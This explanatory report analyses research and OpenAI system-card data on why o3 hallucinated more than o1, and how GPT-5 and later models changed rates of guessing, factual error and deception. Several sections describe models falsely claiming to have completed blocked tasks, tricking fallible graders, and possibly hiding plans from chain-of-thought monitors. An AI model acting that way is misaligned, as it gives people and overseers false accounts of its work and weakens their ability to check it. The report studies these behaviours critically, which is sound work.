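Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem came with an instruction telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A right answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0.

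They then gave the models problems with no answer, such as word problems with a necessary number missing. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. All four models declined less often after training, and most had rates near zero.

Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The same Qwen model now declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and two of the other three models improved about as much. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. The change modestly reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on a test of school maths, from 90% to 85%.

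The training also made the Qwen model decline more unanswerable questions outside maths, such as where all aliens are located. On a set made up only of such questions, the share it declined rose from 9% to 99%. But Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on maths, so the model may also have begun to decline factual questions it could have answered.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, studied a problem closer to the failure that OpenAI measured in o3, because they trained and tested their models on factual questions. They compared two rewards with the same training method. The binary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

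The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under the binary reward, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so it never scores above the average, and it falls below whenever another response in the group is right. Training can therefore only make abstention less likely. Under the ternary reward, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a right one.

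These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, averaged over four sets of questions. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| No documents, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| No documents, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
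| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| With documents, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| With documents, ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

When Llama had no documents to consult, the binary reward changed its answers in much the same way as o3's differed from o1's on PersonQA. Llama gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and it stopped abstaining. The share of its attempted answers that were wrong barely changed, so nearly all the extra errors came from answering questions it used to decline. The ternary reward, applied to the same model with the same method, had the opposite effect. This contrast is the best evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can cause a rise like o3's.

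When Llama could read retrieved documents, the binary reward reduced its wrong answers, because the model learned to find more of the right ones. Qwen2.5-7B, the other model in the study, got slightly worse in that setting, with wrong answers rising from 46.5% to 50.1%. So the harm from this reward depends on how much accuracy a model can gain to offset its extra guessing, and a model tested on what it remembers can gain little.

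The same figures suggest that a developer can cut hallucination by changing its own reward. Kalai and colleagues, who claim that the whole field has to change its tests, would probably reply that such a model would look worse on the usual leaderboards. This is true of Llama. Without documents, the ternary version got 31.0% of questions right and the binary version 36.7%, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the binary version higher, even though it was wrong three times as often. The tests may discourage a developer from using the better reward, but they don't prevent it.

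Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, for some of which they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find the answer. They then compared the binary reward with one that also depends on the confidence *q* that the model states:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − (*q* − (1 if right, otherwise 0))²

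A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If a model's stated confidence equals its true chance *p* of being right, it scores *p*² on average, and any other stated confidence scores less. Guessing is still rewarded, provided that the stated confidence is low.

On six other kinds of question, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the binary reward and 0.21 after training with the new one. On the kind of question used in training, the binary reward narrowed the gap from 0.53 to 0.37. It therefore widened the gap only on unfamiliar tasks, which is relevant to o3 if, as seems likely, OpenAI concentrated its training on maths and code. But accuracy on those tasks hardly changed (53.3% before and 53.9% after), so in this experiment misplaced confidence grew without a rise in wrong answers.

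*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in Tülu 3, a model trained by others, who published a copy after each stage of training. The paper tested these copies on questions that a model should decline to answer. The earlier stages, which used example answers and then pairs of better and worse answers, mostly made the model better at declining. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse. That stage changed the tasks as well as the reward, so it is weaker evidence about the reward than the *TruthRL* comparison, but it comes from a training process that was not designed as an experiment on hallucination.

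All of these models are much smaller than o3, and the experiments used simple rewards, whereas OpenAI has not disclosed the rewards it used to train o3. The experiments establish that this mechanism exists and is strong, but not that it operated in o3.

### Reasoning models from other developers

If reasoning training generally made models less truthful, it should have done so at other companies too. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a range of reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, or the nearest available ones, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. Their main finding was that the results depend on how the developer trained the model. The table gives some of their figures.

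| Reasoning model | Compared with | Training | SimpleQA right | TriviaQA right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
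| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Worked examples only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that training a model to imitate worked examples of reasoning and then putting it through reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known reasoning model outside OpenAI at the time, improved on both tests, and they contrast it with o3.

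The contrast between DeepSeek-R1 and o3 is weaker than it looks, because the DeepSeek-R1 figures count only right answers. By that measure, o3 also improved on o1, even as it stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 could have done the same, and these figures wouldn't show it. They do show that DeepSeek-R1 hadn't lost knowledge, but apparently o3 hadn't either.

Guessing alone can't explain the models that got worse. A model that starts to guess should get slightly more questions right, since some guesses succeed, but MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two-thirds of its right answers on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues describe two faults in models trained by a single stage. The models repeat the same mistaken idea in new words, and they give final answers that don't match their reasoning. Either fault could make a model miss a question it would once have got right. OpenAI's scores for o3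 show no similar collapse, though the totals could hide smaller losses of this kind.

Kirichenko and colleagues' study is the one people most often cite for the claim that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. They assembled 20 sets of questions, which include more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, and tested 20 models on them. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false assumption, and others omit an essential detail, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much medicine to give it. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

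The study's main result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from only two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, each compared with the ordinary model it was trained from. Both learned by imitating another model's worked examples and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the reward that Transluce and others suspected in o3, and the study's Tülu 3 result is more relevant. OpenAI's o1, which did go through large-scale reinforcement learning, ranked among the better models on average, slightly behind GPT-4o.

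Studies using other tests have found the same pattern. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) gave eight reasoning models that accept images five tests of what is in a picture, and found that all eight hallucinated more across the tests than the ordinary models they came from. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones, but the difference depended on the question. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but failed much more often when asked what it meant, or for its date or place. This resembles o3's results in April, when it chose "unknown" from a list of options as readily as o1 but seldom volunteered that answer on PersonQA.

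Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models that have gone through the full training process hallucinate more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more but treats the question as open for fully trained ones. Those models matter most here because flagship products like o3 are usually fully trained.

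### Does thinking longer cause the errors?

A reasoning model might hallucinate more because of how its developer trained it, or because a long chain of thought gives it more chances to reason its way to a wrong answer. Researchers can separate these two possibilities by varying how long a single model reasons.

Kirichenko and colleagues varied how long s1.1 could reason, cutting it off at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With more reasoning, the model solved more problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of questions and less often on another. The results were mixed for o1, whose reasoning effort users can adjust.

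Tests of newer models find that more reasoning has little effect on hallucination. In *PhantomBench*, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks a model's statements against a reference model of a small world, found that GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and with it set to high. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 7.2% to 8.0%. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 25.9%.

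Switching off a model's reasoning doesn't undo its training, so these results mostly rule out the thinking itself and make the training the likelier cause. That fits what researchers find in the chains of thought. Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models express doubt there but still give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognize when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

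Less encouragingly, Yao and colleagues found that models trained by worked examples alone or reinforcement learning alone had lost some of the information about their uncertainty from their internal activity. If o3 kept this information, a developer could fix the problem by rewarding the model for admitting doubt, but the repair would be harder if the information had gone. Both findings could be right because they concern different tasks, unsolvable problems in one and factual questions in the other.

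### What is still missing for o3

The reward theory explains the direction of the change from o1 to o3 well. It predicts fewer abstentions, somewhat more right answers and many more wrong ones, as happened on PersonQA. It can also explain o3's higher error rate on the questions it attempted, because models that abstain more often usually skip the hard ones.

But the theory doesn't explain the timing of the change. Developers were using right-or-wrong tests long before o3, and OpenAI presumably used right-or-wrong rewards for o1 as well. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that o1 would have stopped abstaining too. In the *TruthRL* experiment, the binary reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero. Yet o1 declined to answer 37% of PersonQA questions, and o3-mini, released less than three months before o3, declined nearly two-thirds.

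Something in the training of those earlier models must have protected their habit of abstaining, or the reward must have had little effect on their answers to questions about people. Whatever weakened that protection in o3 would then have caused the rise. OpenAI might have trained o3 for longer with the same reward, used fewer examples of admitting ignorance, or relied on tools to supply the facts. Each would fit the scores, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

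OpenAI's example in the September announcement supports this reading. On SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and the small GPT-5 reasoning model abstained on 52%, yet they answered almost the same share correctly. OpenAI changed its training in the four months between the two releases while the industry's tests stayed the same, and the change in training mattered far more than the leaderboards.

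That announcement doesn't mention o3. The theory paper explains why hallucinations persist after training and suggests that current methods may make them worse, but it doesn't examine why one OpenAI reasoning model hallucinated more than its predecessor. The April system card had only the remark about more claims and the call for research, so none of the three gives a cause specific to o3.

This general theory of hallucination doesn't explain why o3 hallucinated more than o1, so it is the intermediate result by the standard set at the start. The experiments on small models make its central mechanism credible and show that changing the reward can remove most of the effect. Testing whether the same thing happened in o3 would require repeating part of its training with a different reward and running PersonQA on both versions. Only OpenAI has the model, training data and questions needed to do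 that.

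## What GPT-5 changed, and by how much

OpenAI made several changes to its training for GPT-5 and reported lower rates of nearly every kind of falsehood it had measured in o3. The reductions ranged from 13% on one test to 90% on another. Because OpenAI made the changes together, we can't tell from these results which one had the largest effect.

GPT-5 is a set of models. In ChatGPT, a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, and a router (a program that picks the model for each request) sends harder ones to a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI's most impressive figures compare gpt-5-thinking with o3, so they don't describe the model that most users got most of the time.

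### What OpenAI changed in training

To reduce factual errors, OpenAI trained the models to browse the web more effectively and to make fewer mistakes when relying on memory. Memory mattered because many companies that build on the models query them without a search tool. OpenAI doesn't describe its method for either. It may, for instance, have changed the reward for wrong answers or added training examples in which the model admits ignorance.

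OpenAI is more specific about deception. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. There were three kinds:

- coding jobs with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing hardware, no network access or far too much work
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes
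- requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there

OpenAI chose these settings because it had seen "particularly pronounced problems with deception from earlier reasoning models" in them.

When OpenAI describes o3's false claims about its own actions, it also cites an outside study, Transluce's April report *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Neil Chowdhury and four colleagues. The citation shows that OpenAI accepted the finding, but not that the study prompted the new training.

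In the same part of the card, OpenAI writes that deception may come from reinforcement learning, where models may learn to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows doubt, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It also lists deceptive text in the pretraining data as a possible source. The remedy targets the first cause and resembles what Shi and colleagues did when they mixed unanswerable problems into a small model's training. Its success is some evidence that OpenAI was right about the cause, though rewarding honesty could also suppress deception that began for another reason.

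### How much less the new model misled people

The table gives the main results for the two large reasoning models. The AbstentionBench figures are the share of questions a model answered when it should have declined.

| Setting | What is counted | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts, with search | Claims containing an error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Everyday prompts, with search | Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
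| Everyday conversations | Responses flagged as deceptive | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| Coding jobs with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Missing images | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| AbstentionBench | Failures to decline | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, without search | Wrong answers | 46% | 40% | 13% |

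Deception fell most on the tests that resembled the new training. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on blocked coding jobs, broken tools and missing inputs, then tested it on the same three kinds of problem. The coding result was at least fairly broad, since deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. On AbstentionBench, which contains a much wider range of unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. What it learned from impossible tasks carried over only weakly to these questions.

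Deception in everyday conversations fell by more than half, and the true improvement may be larger. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly flags the same share of honest responses from both models, the false alarms add about the same amount to both rates, which makes the percentage reduction look smaller than it is. For example, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and OpenAI's estimated recall of 84%, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking, a reduction of 71%. The false-alarm rate can't be much above 2.1%, or the monitor would have flagged gpt-5-thinking more often than it did.

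The improvement would be smaller than it looks if gpt-5-thinking had learned to keep its plans out of its chain of thought, where the monitor looks for them. OpenAI published evidence against this in a section it added to the card on 24 April 2026. On average across its tests, a monitor could infer more about gpt-5-thinking's behaviour from its chain of thought than about o3's. gpt-5-thinking was also about as poor as o3 at controlling what it wrote there when a user told it to. The monitor in that study was gpt-5-thinking itself, which makes the result less independent than one would like. (The matching section of the o3 card also carries the date 24 April, so it probably dates from 2026 too, rather than from the week after o3's launch.)

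Deception rose in one category: gpt-5-thinking more often omitted citations that its instructions required, although in many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite. OpenAI said it was concerning that its models might still deceive users in a small fraction of interactions. If gpt-5-thinking's true rate is 2%, someone would need to read about 34 responses to have an even chance of seeing a deceptive one, compared with about 15 for o3.

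A model can also reduce its factual errors by saying less. OpenAI reports that the average number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 for o3 to 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking. Given the error rates, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, of which 1.1 were wrong, and gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5, of which 0.3 were wrong. If gpt-5-thinking had made 7.5 claims at o3's error rate, nearly 1.0 of them would have been wrong. Saying less therefore explains about a fifth of the drop in wrong claims, and the lower error rate explains the rest.

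The fast model, gpt-5-main, improved less than gpt-5-thinking and lost more correct claims. The share of wrong claims fell from 12.9% for GPT-4o to 9.6% for gpt-5-main, and the share of responses with a major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%. But correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. On average, users who moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main got 0.9 fewer correct claims per response and about 0.4 fewer wrong ones. A user who cares mainly about avoiding errors might accept that trade, but it is much less attractive than the one with gpt-5-thinking.

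OpenAI simplified these results when it launched GPT-5. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* quotes the company's claim that, when thinking, the model's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. That figure almost certainly comes from the 78% fall in responses with a *major* error. OpenAI didn't publish how many responses contained an error of any size.

The improvement was larger on health questions. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking hallucinated about one-eighth as often as o3 on a set of difficult health conversations that at least two physicians had checked. This matters more than the average improvement because a false answer about medicine can do much more damage than one about an award or an album.

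### Did the models know more, or abstain more?

The SimpleQA scores, measured without web search, can distinguish between these two possibilities. OpenAI published the abstention rates for the two small models, and the rates for the large ones can be calculated from their other scores.

| SimpleQA, August 2025 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
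| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking gave 6 fewer wrong answers than o3. It abstained on 5 more and answered 1 more correctly, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from abstaining and at most one-sixth from knowing more. Even that sixth is doubtful, because OpenAI rounded the scores and an actual gain near zero could appear as 1 point.

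The small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, improved on o4-mini entirely by abstaining more often. It abstained on 51 more questions, and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones.

gpt-5-thinking-mini was good at choosing which questions to skip. If o4-mini had skipped 51 of its 99 attempted questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers, and 76% of its remaining answers would still have been wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave only 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini, and 54% of its attempts were wrong. It must therefore have had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and the new training made it act on that information.

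gpt-5-thinking-mini still didn't abstain enough for many purposes, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. If a right answer adds a point and a wrong one subtracts a point, it scores −4 per 100 questions, slightly worse than a model that never answers. o4-mini scores −51, o3 scores 8 and gpt-5-thinking scores 15. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking is still more useful than gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it abstains far less.

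Two other OpenAI models make it more likely that the new training caused the small model's change. On 5 August, two days before GPT-5, the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, reasoning models that anyone can download. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to o3's, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b got 17% of questions right and 78% wrong, and abstained on 5%. It got somewhat fewer questions right than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave three times as many wrong answers.

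OpenAI attributed the open models' poor scores to their small size, as it had with o4-mini in April. The smallest GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, is a counterexample, as o3-mini was on PersonQA. It answered 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly, fewer than gpt-oss-120b, but it abstained on 58% and got 31% wrong. By August 2025, OpenAI therefore had a way to prevent most of the guessing, but either did not apply it to every model it released or did not always apply it successfully.

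### Longer answers from memory

The large model's small gain on SimpleQA is hard to reconcile with its much better results on longer answers. OpenAI tested longer answers with prompts from two public sets. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI ran the models without search, and ran the reasoning models with search as well. The table shows the share of claims that were wrong.

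| Prompts | GPT-4o, from memory | o3, from memory | gpt-5-thinking, from memory | o3, with search | gpt-5-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.9% | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 5.6% | 24.2% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

gpt-5-thinking's error rate was between five and seven times lower than o3's on every set, with or without search. Better browsing therefore can't be the whole explanation for the gains in everyday use. gpt-5-thinking even had a lower error rate from memory than o3 had when it could look things up.

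The sixfold drop in false biographical claims from o3 to gpt-5-thinking probably came from more careful selection of facts. Better knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since gpt-5-thinking's accuracy on SimpleQA was barely higher than o3's. Each SimpleQA question requires one particular fact, so a model that lacks it can only guess or abstain. In a biography, a model can leave out an uncertain date without telling the reader. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims each model made in these tests, so gpt-5-thinking's biographies may also have been shorter or vaguer.

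From memory, o3's error rate on these prompts was four to seven times that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's older, non-reasoning chatbot, although o3 did better on both SimpleQA and PersonQA. This may be because a model that tends to make more claims has far more room to do so in a biography than in a reply of a few words. For longer writing, GPT-5 mostly brought OpenAI's reasoning models back to the level GPT-4o had already reached.

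OpenAI left o1 out of this comparison. In September 2024, it had found on a different test that o1-preview made errors about as often as GPT-4o in open-ended text. This suggests that the error rate rose only after o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

OpenAI used o3 to grade the longer answers. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in a response, and other copies checked them in batches of ten, using up to three web searches per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. o3 is itself known to make things up, which could have made its grading unreliable. But it marked only 0.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims about concepts as false when that model could search the web, so it can't have often marked true claims as false in that test.

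o3 could still have missed many false claims. If it missed half of them from every model, all the error rates would be too low but the ratios between them would be correct. The ratios would be wrong only if o3 caught one model's errors more easily than another's. It might, for example, have believed its own mistakes more readily, which would make GPT-5's true advantage larger. Or gpt-5-thinking's remaining errors might have been subtler and harder to catch, which would make it smaller. Neither seems likely to account for a fivefold difference.

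Definitions matter more for the deception tests. After OpenAI published its card, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* applied a stricter definition of deception to one of its own tests, an impossible coding task, and the measured rate of covert actions fell from 57% to 2.1%. OpenAI's deception rates on blocked coding jobs, 47% for o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking, could be just as sensitive to the definition. They are good evidence that gpt-5-thinking behaved better than o3 under the same definition, but weak evidence of how often either model deceived anyone.

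Another difficulty is that the older models' scores changed between cards. In April, OpenAI reported that o3 got 51% of SimpleQA questions wrong, but the GPT-5 card gives 46%. Measured from the April score, gpt-5-thinking reduced wrong answers by 11 points, and o3 itself had already made up 5 of them. o4-mini changed much more on PersonQA:

| o4-mini on PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error per attempt |
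|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 50% |

A quarter of o4-mini's wrong answers on this test had become abstentions, with no loss of right answers. OpenAI may have updated o4-mini over the summer, as it seems to have updated o1 before April, in which case users got part of the improvement before GPT-5 was released. Or it may have changed the test's instructions, questions or grading, which would make scores from different system cards harder to compare. OpenAI does not say which happened.

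The GPT-5 card's hallucination results leave out PersonQA, the test that produced the headlines in April, so the card offers no comparison on it. OpenAI was still using the test. It reported PersonQA scores in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, and for the open models two days before the GPT-5 card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October, measures hallucination only with SimpleQA.

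OpenAI may have published a PersonQA score for GPT-5 elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page it updates between launches, included PersonQA in May. A later summary by xinli95, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists PersonQA alongside SimpleQA Verified, the cleaner set of questions, which suggests that OpenAI kept using PersonQA. OpenAI could easily have put the result in the card, and it gives no reason for leaving it out.

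OpenAI confirmed in the July card that the models had taken the April tests without search. With search, o3 got 4.6% of SimpleQA questions and 2.4% of PersonQA questions wrong, compared with 33% on PersonQA in April. For short factual questions, a search tool removed far more errors than GPT-5's new training did. Search helps much less with the longer, messier requests that people make in ChatGPT. One in eight of o3's claims there was wrong even though it could search.

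Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a product to sell. Outsiders can repeat the tests on SimpleQA, LongFact, FActScore and AbstentionBench, because their questions are public, but they can't repeat the measurements on everyday conversations. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports independent tests, done after the launch, in which GPT-5 also had a lower rate than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.6%) and xAI's Grok 4 (4.8%). Rates that low suggest a much easier task than SimpleQA without search. The comparison with GPT-4o supports OpenAI's general claim of progress, but it doesn't test whether GPT-5 corrected what went wrong in o3.

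### Which parts of the regression GPT-5 fixed

The original problem was that o3 gave more false answers than o1, so the best test of a fix is whether GPT-5 did as well as o1. OpenAI's card compares the GPT-5 models' hallucination rates only with those of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o. The only direct comparison available is with o1's SimpleQA scores from April, which were 47% right, 44% wrong and 9% abstentions. gpt-5-thinking did better, with 55% right and 40% wrong. But the 4-point difference in wrong answers is smaller than the 5-point change in o3's score between cards, so it is safer to say that GPT-5 returned to o1's level than that it surpassed it.

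The evidence is indirect on facts about people, where o3 had slipped furthest. The drop in false biographical claims from 24.2% to 3.7% is a strong sign of improvement, but the biographies were of well-known people, and the model's answers could include any facts about them. PersonQA uses set questions, which is much closer to the situation in which o3 guessed. gpt-5-thinking could have improved greatly on biographies and yet have answered PersonQA questions it should have declined, just as it still attempted 95% of SimpleQA questions.

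This willingness to guess is the clearest part of the regression that GPT-5 left in place. Unlike the small model, which stopped guessing, the large model still answered almost every question from memory, and 42% of those answers were wrong. OpenAI may have accepted this because the large model would lose more right answers by abstaining, or because it expected ChatGPT to use search. Neither reason did much to protect developers who used gpt-5-thinking without search.

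GPT-5 improved much more convincingly on the errors people encountered in ChatGPT. The rate of wrong claims fell by about two-thirds when the model was thinking, and the rate of responses flagged as deceptive fell by more than half, with little loss of correct information. No comparable figures exist for o1, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-5 returned to an earlier standard or was the company's best result so far.

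## Whether the improvement lasted

Factual errors in ChatGPT stayed down after GPT-5 and probably fell further. False reports about the model's own work became more common in several later models, often when OpenAI had strengthened some other trait, and then became less common again. OpenAI's large models also still guessed when they lacked an answer, a year after this habit had raised o3's hallucination scores in April 2025.

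### OpenAI's results from GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI kept testing for both problems, but it changed the tests so often that the results don't form a single trend. (Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.)

| Model | Factual errors | Deception | Change in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4.5% of claims in everyday use | 2.1% of everyday responses | Starting point |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Level with GPT-5.2 or slightly more | 7.7% of everyday responses | Conversations from a pre-release trial |
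| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Level with earlier models or slightly fewer | 1.6% of everyday responses | Missing-image test split in two |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Not among the card's baseline tests | False reports of tool results about three times as common as in GPT-5.2 | Separate rates for each kind of deception |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 3% fewer responses with an error than GPT-5.4 | Some kinds up, others down | Facts tested on conversations users had flagged |
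| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 | False claims of finished work down about 30% in ChatGPT | Revised method of replaying conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol | A quarter of Sol's rate in coding tests | New and expanded deception tests |

### Factual errors

The improvement was still present in GPT-5.2, four months after GPT-5. OpenAI tested both models in the same way on everyday prompts, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new reasoning model hallucinated about as little as its predecessors or slightly less. With search, its hallucination rate (presumably a share of claims) was below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, tax and current news.

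The baseline tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include factual accuracy. The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), replaces everyday prompts with conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. These conversations are much harder than average, so the error rates on them can't be compared with GPT-5's 4.5%. They probably also favour the newer model, because some of the flagged errors are bound to be ones that only the earlier models would make. A new model would avoid many of these even if it were no better overall.

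Even so, GPT-5.5's responses contained an error only 3% less often, although its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.4 makes 8 claims per response and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 57% of its responses will then contain an error. If GPT-5.5 cuts the chance of error by 23%, to 7.7% per claim, but makes 10 claims, about 55% of its responses will contain one. The average number of wrong claims per response falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. OpenAI had also said that o3 made more claims, but o3's claims had become less reliable, whereas GPT-5.5's had become more reliable.

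The fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT seems to have improved more. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations flagged for factual errors. This improvement came where it was most needed, because GPT-5's fast model had improved much less than its reasoning model in August 2025.

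OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer factual errors for Sol than for GPT-5.5, and significantly fewer repeats of errors that users had flagged. For an update published in August, OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use. GPT-6 Astra then made substantially fewer errors than Sol, and OpenAI found the largest gains at very low reasoning settings.

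The nearest thing to an unbroken series is HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to clinicians' questions against a list of criteria. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |

This test measures the overall quality of medical answers, so a model could score higher without making fewer false statements. More than half of GPT-5.1's drop came from the penalty for its longer answers, since its unadjusted score fell only from 51.0 to 48.0.

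OpenAI produced all of these results, and its new test tends to favor new models. But the comparisons all suggest that the improvement lasted, with no sign that o3's high error rates in everyday use came back.

### False reports about the model's own work

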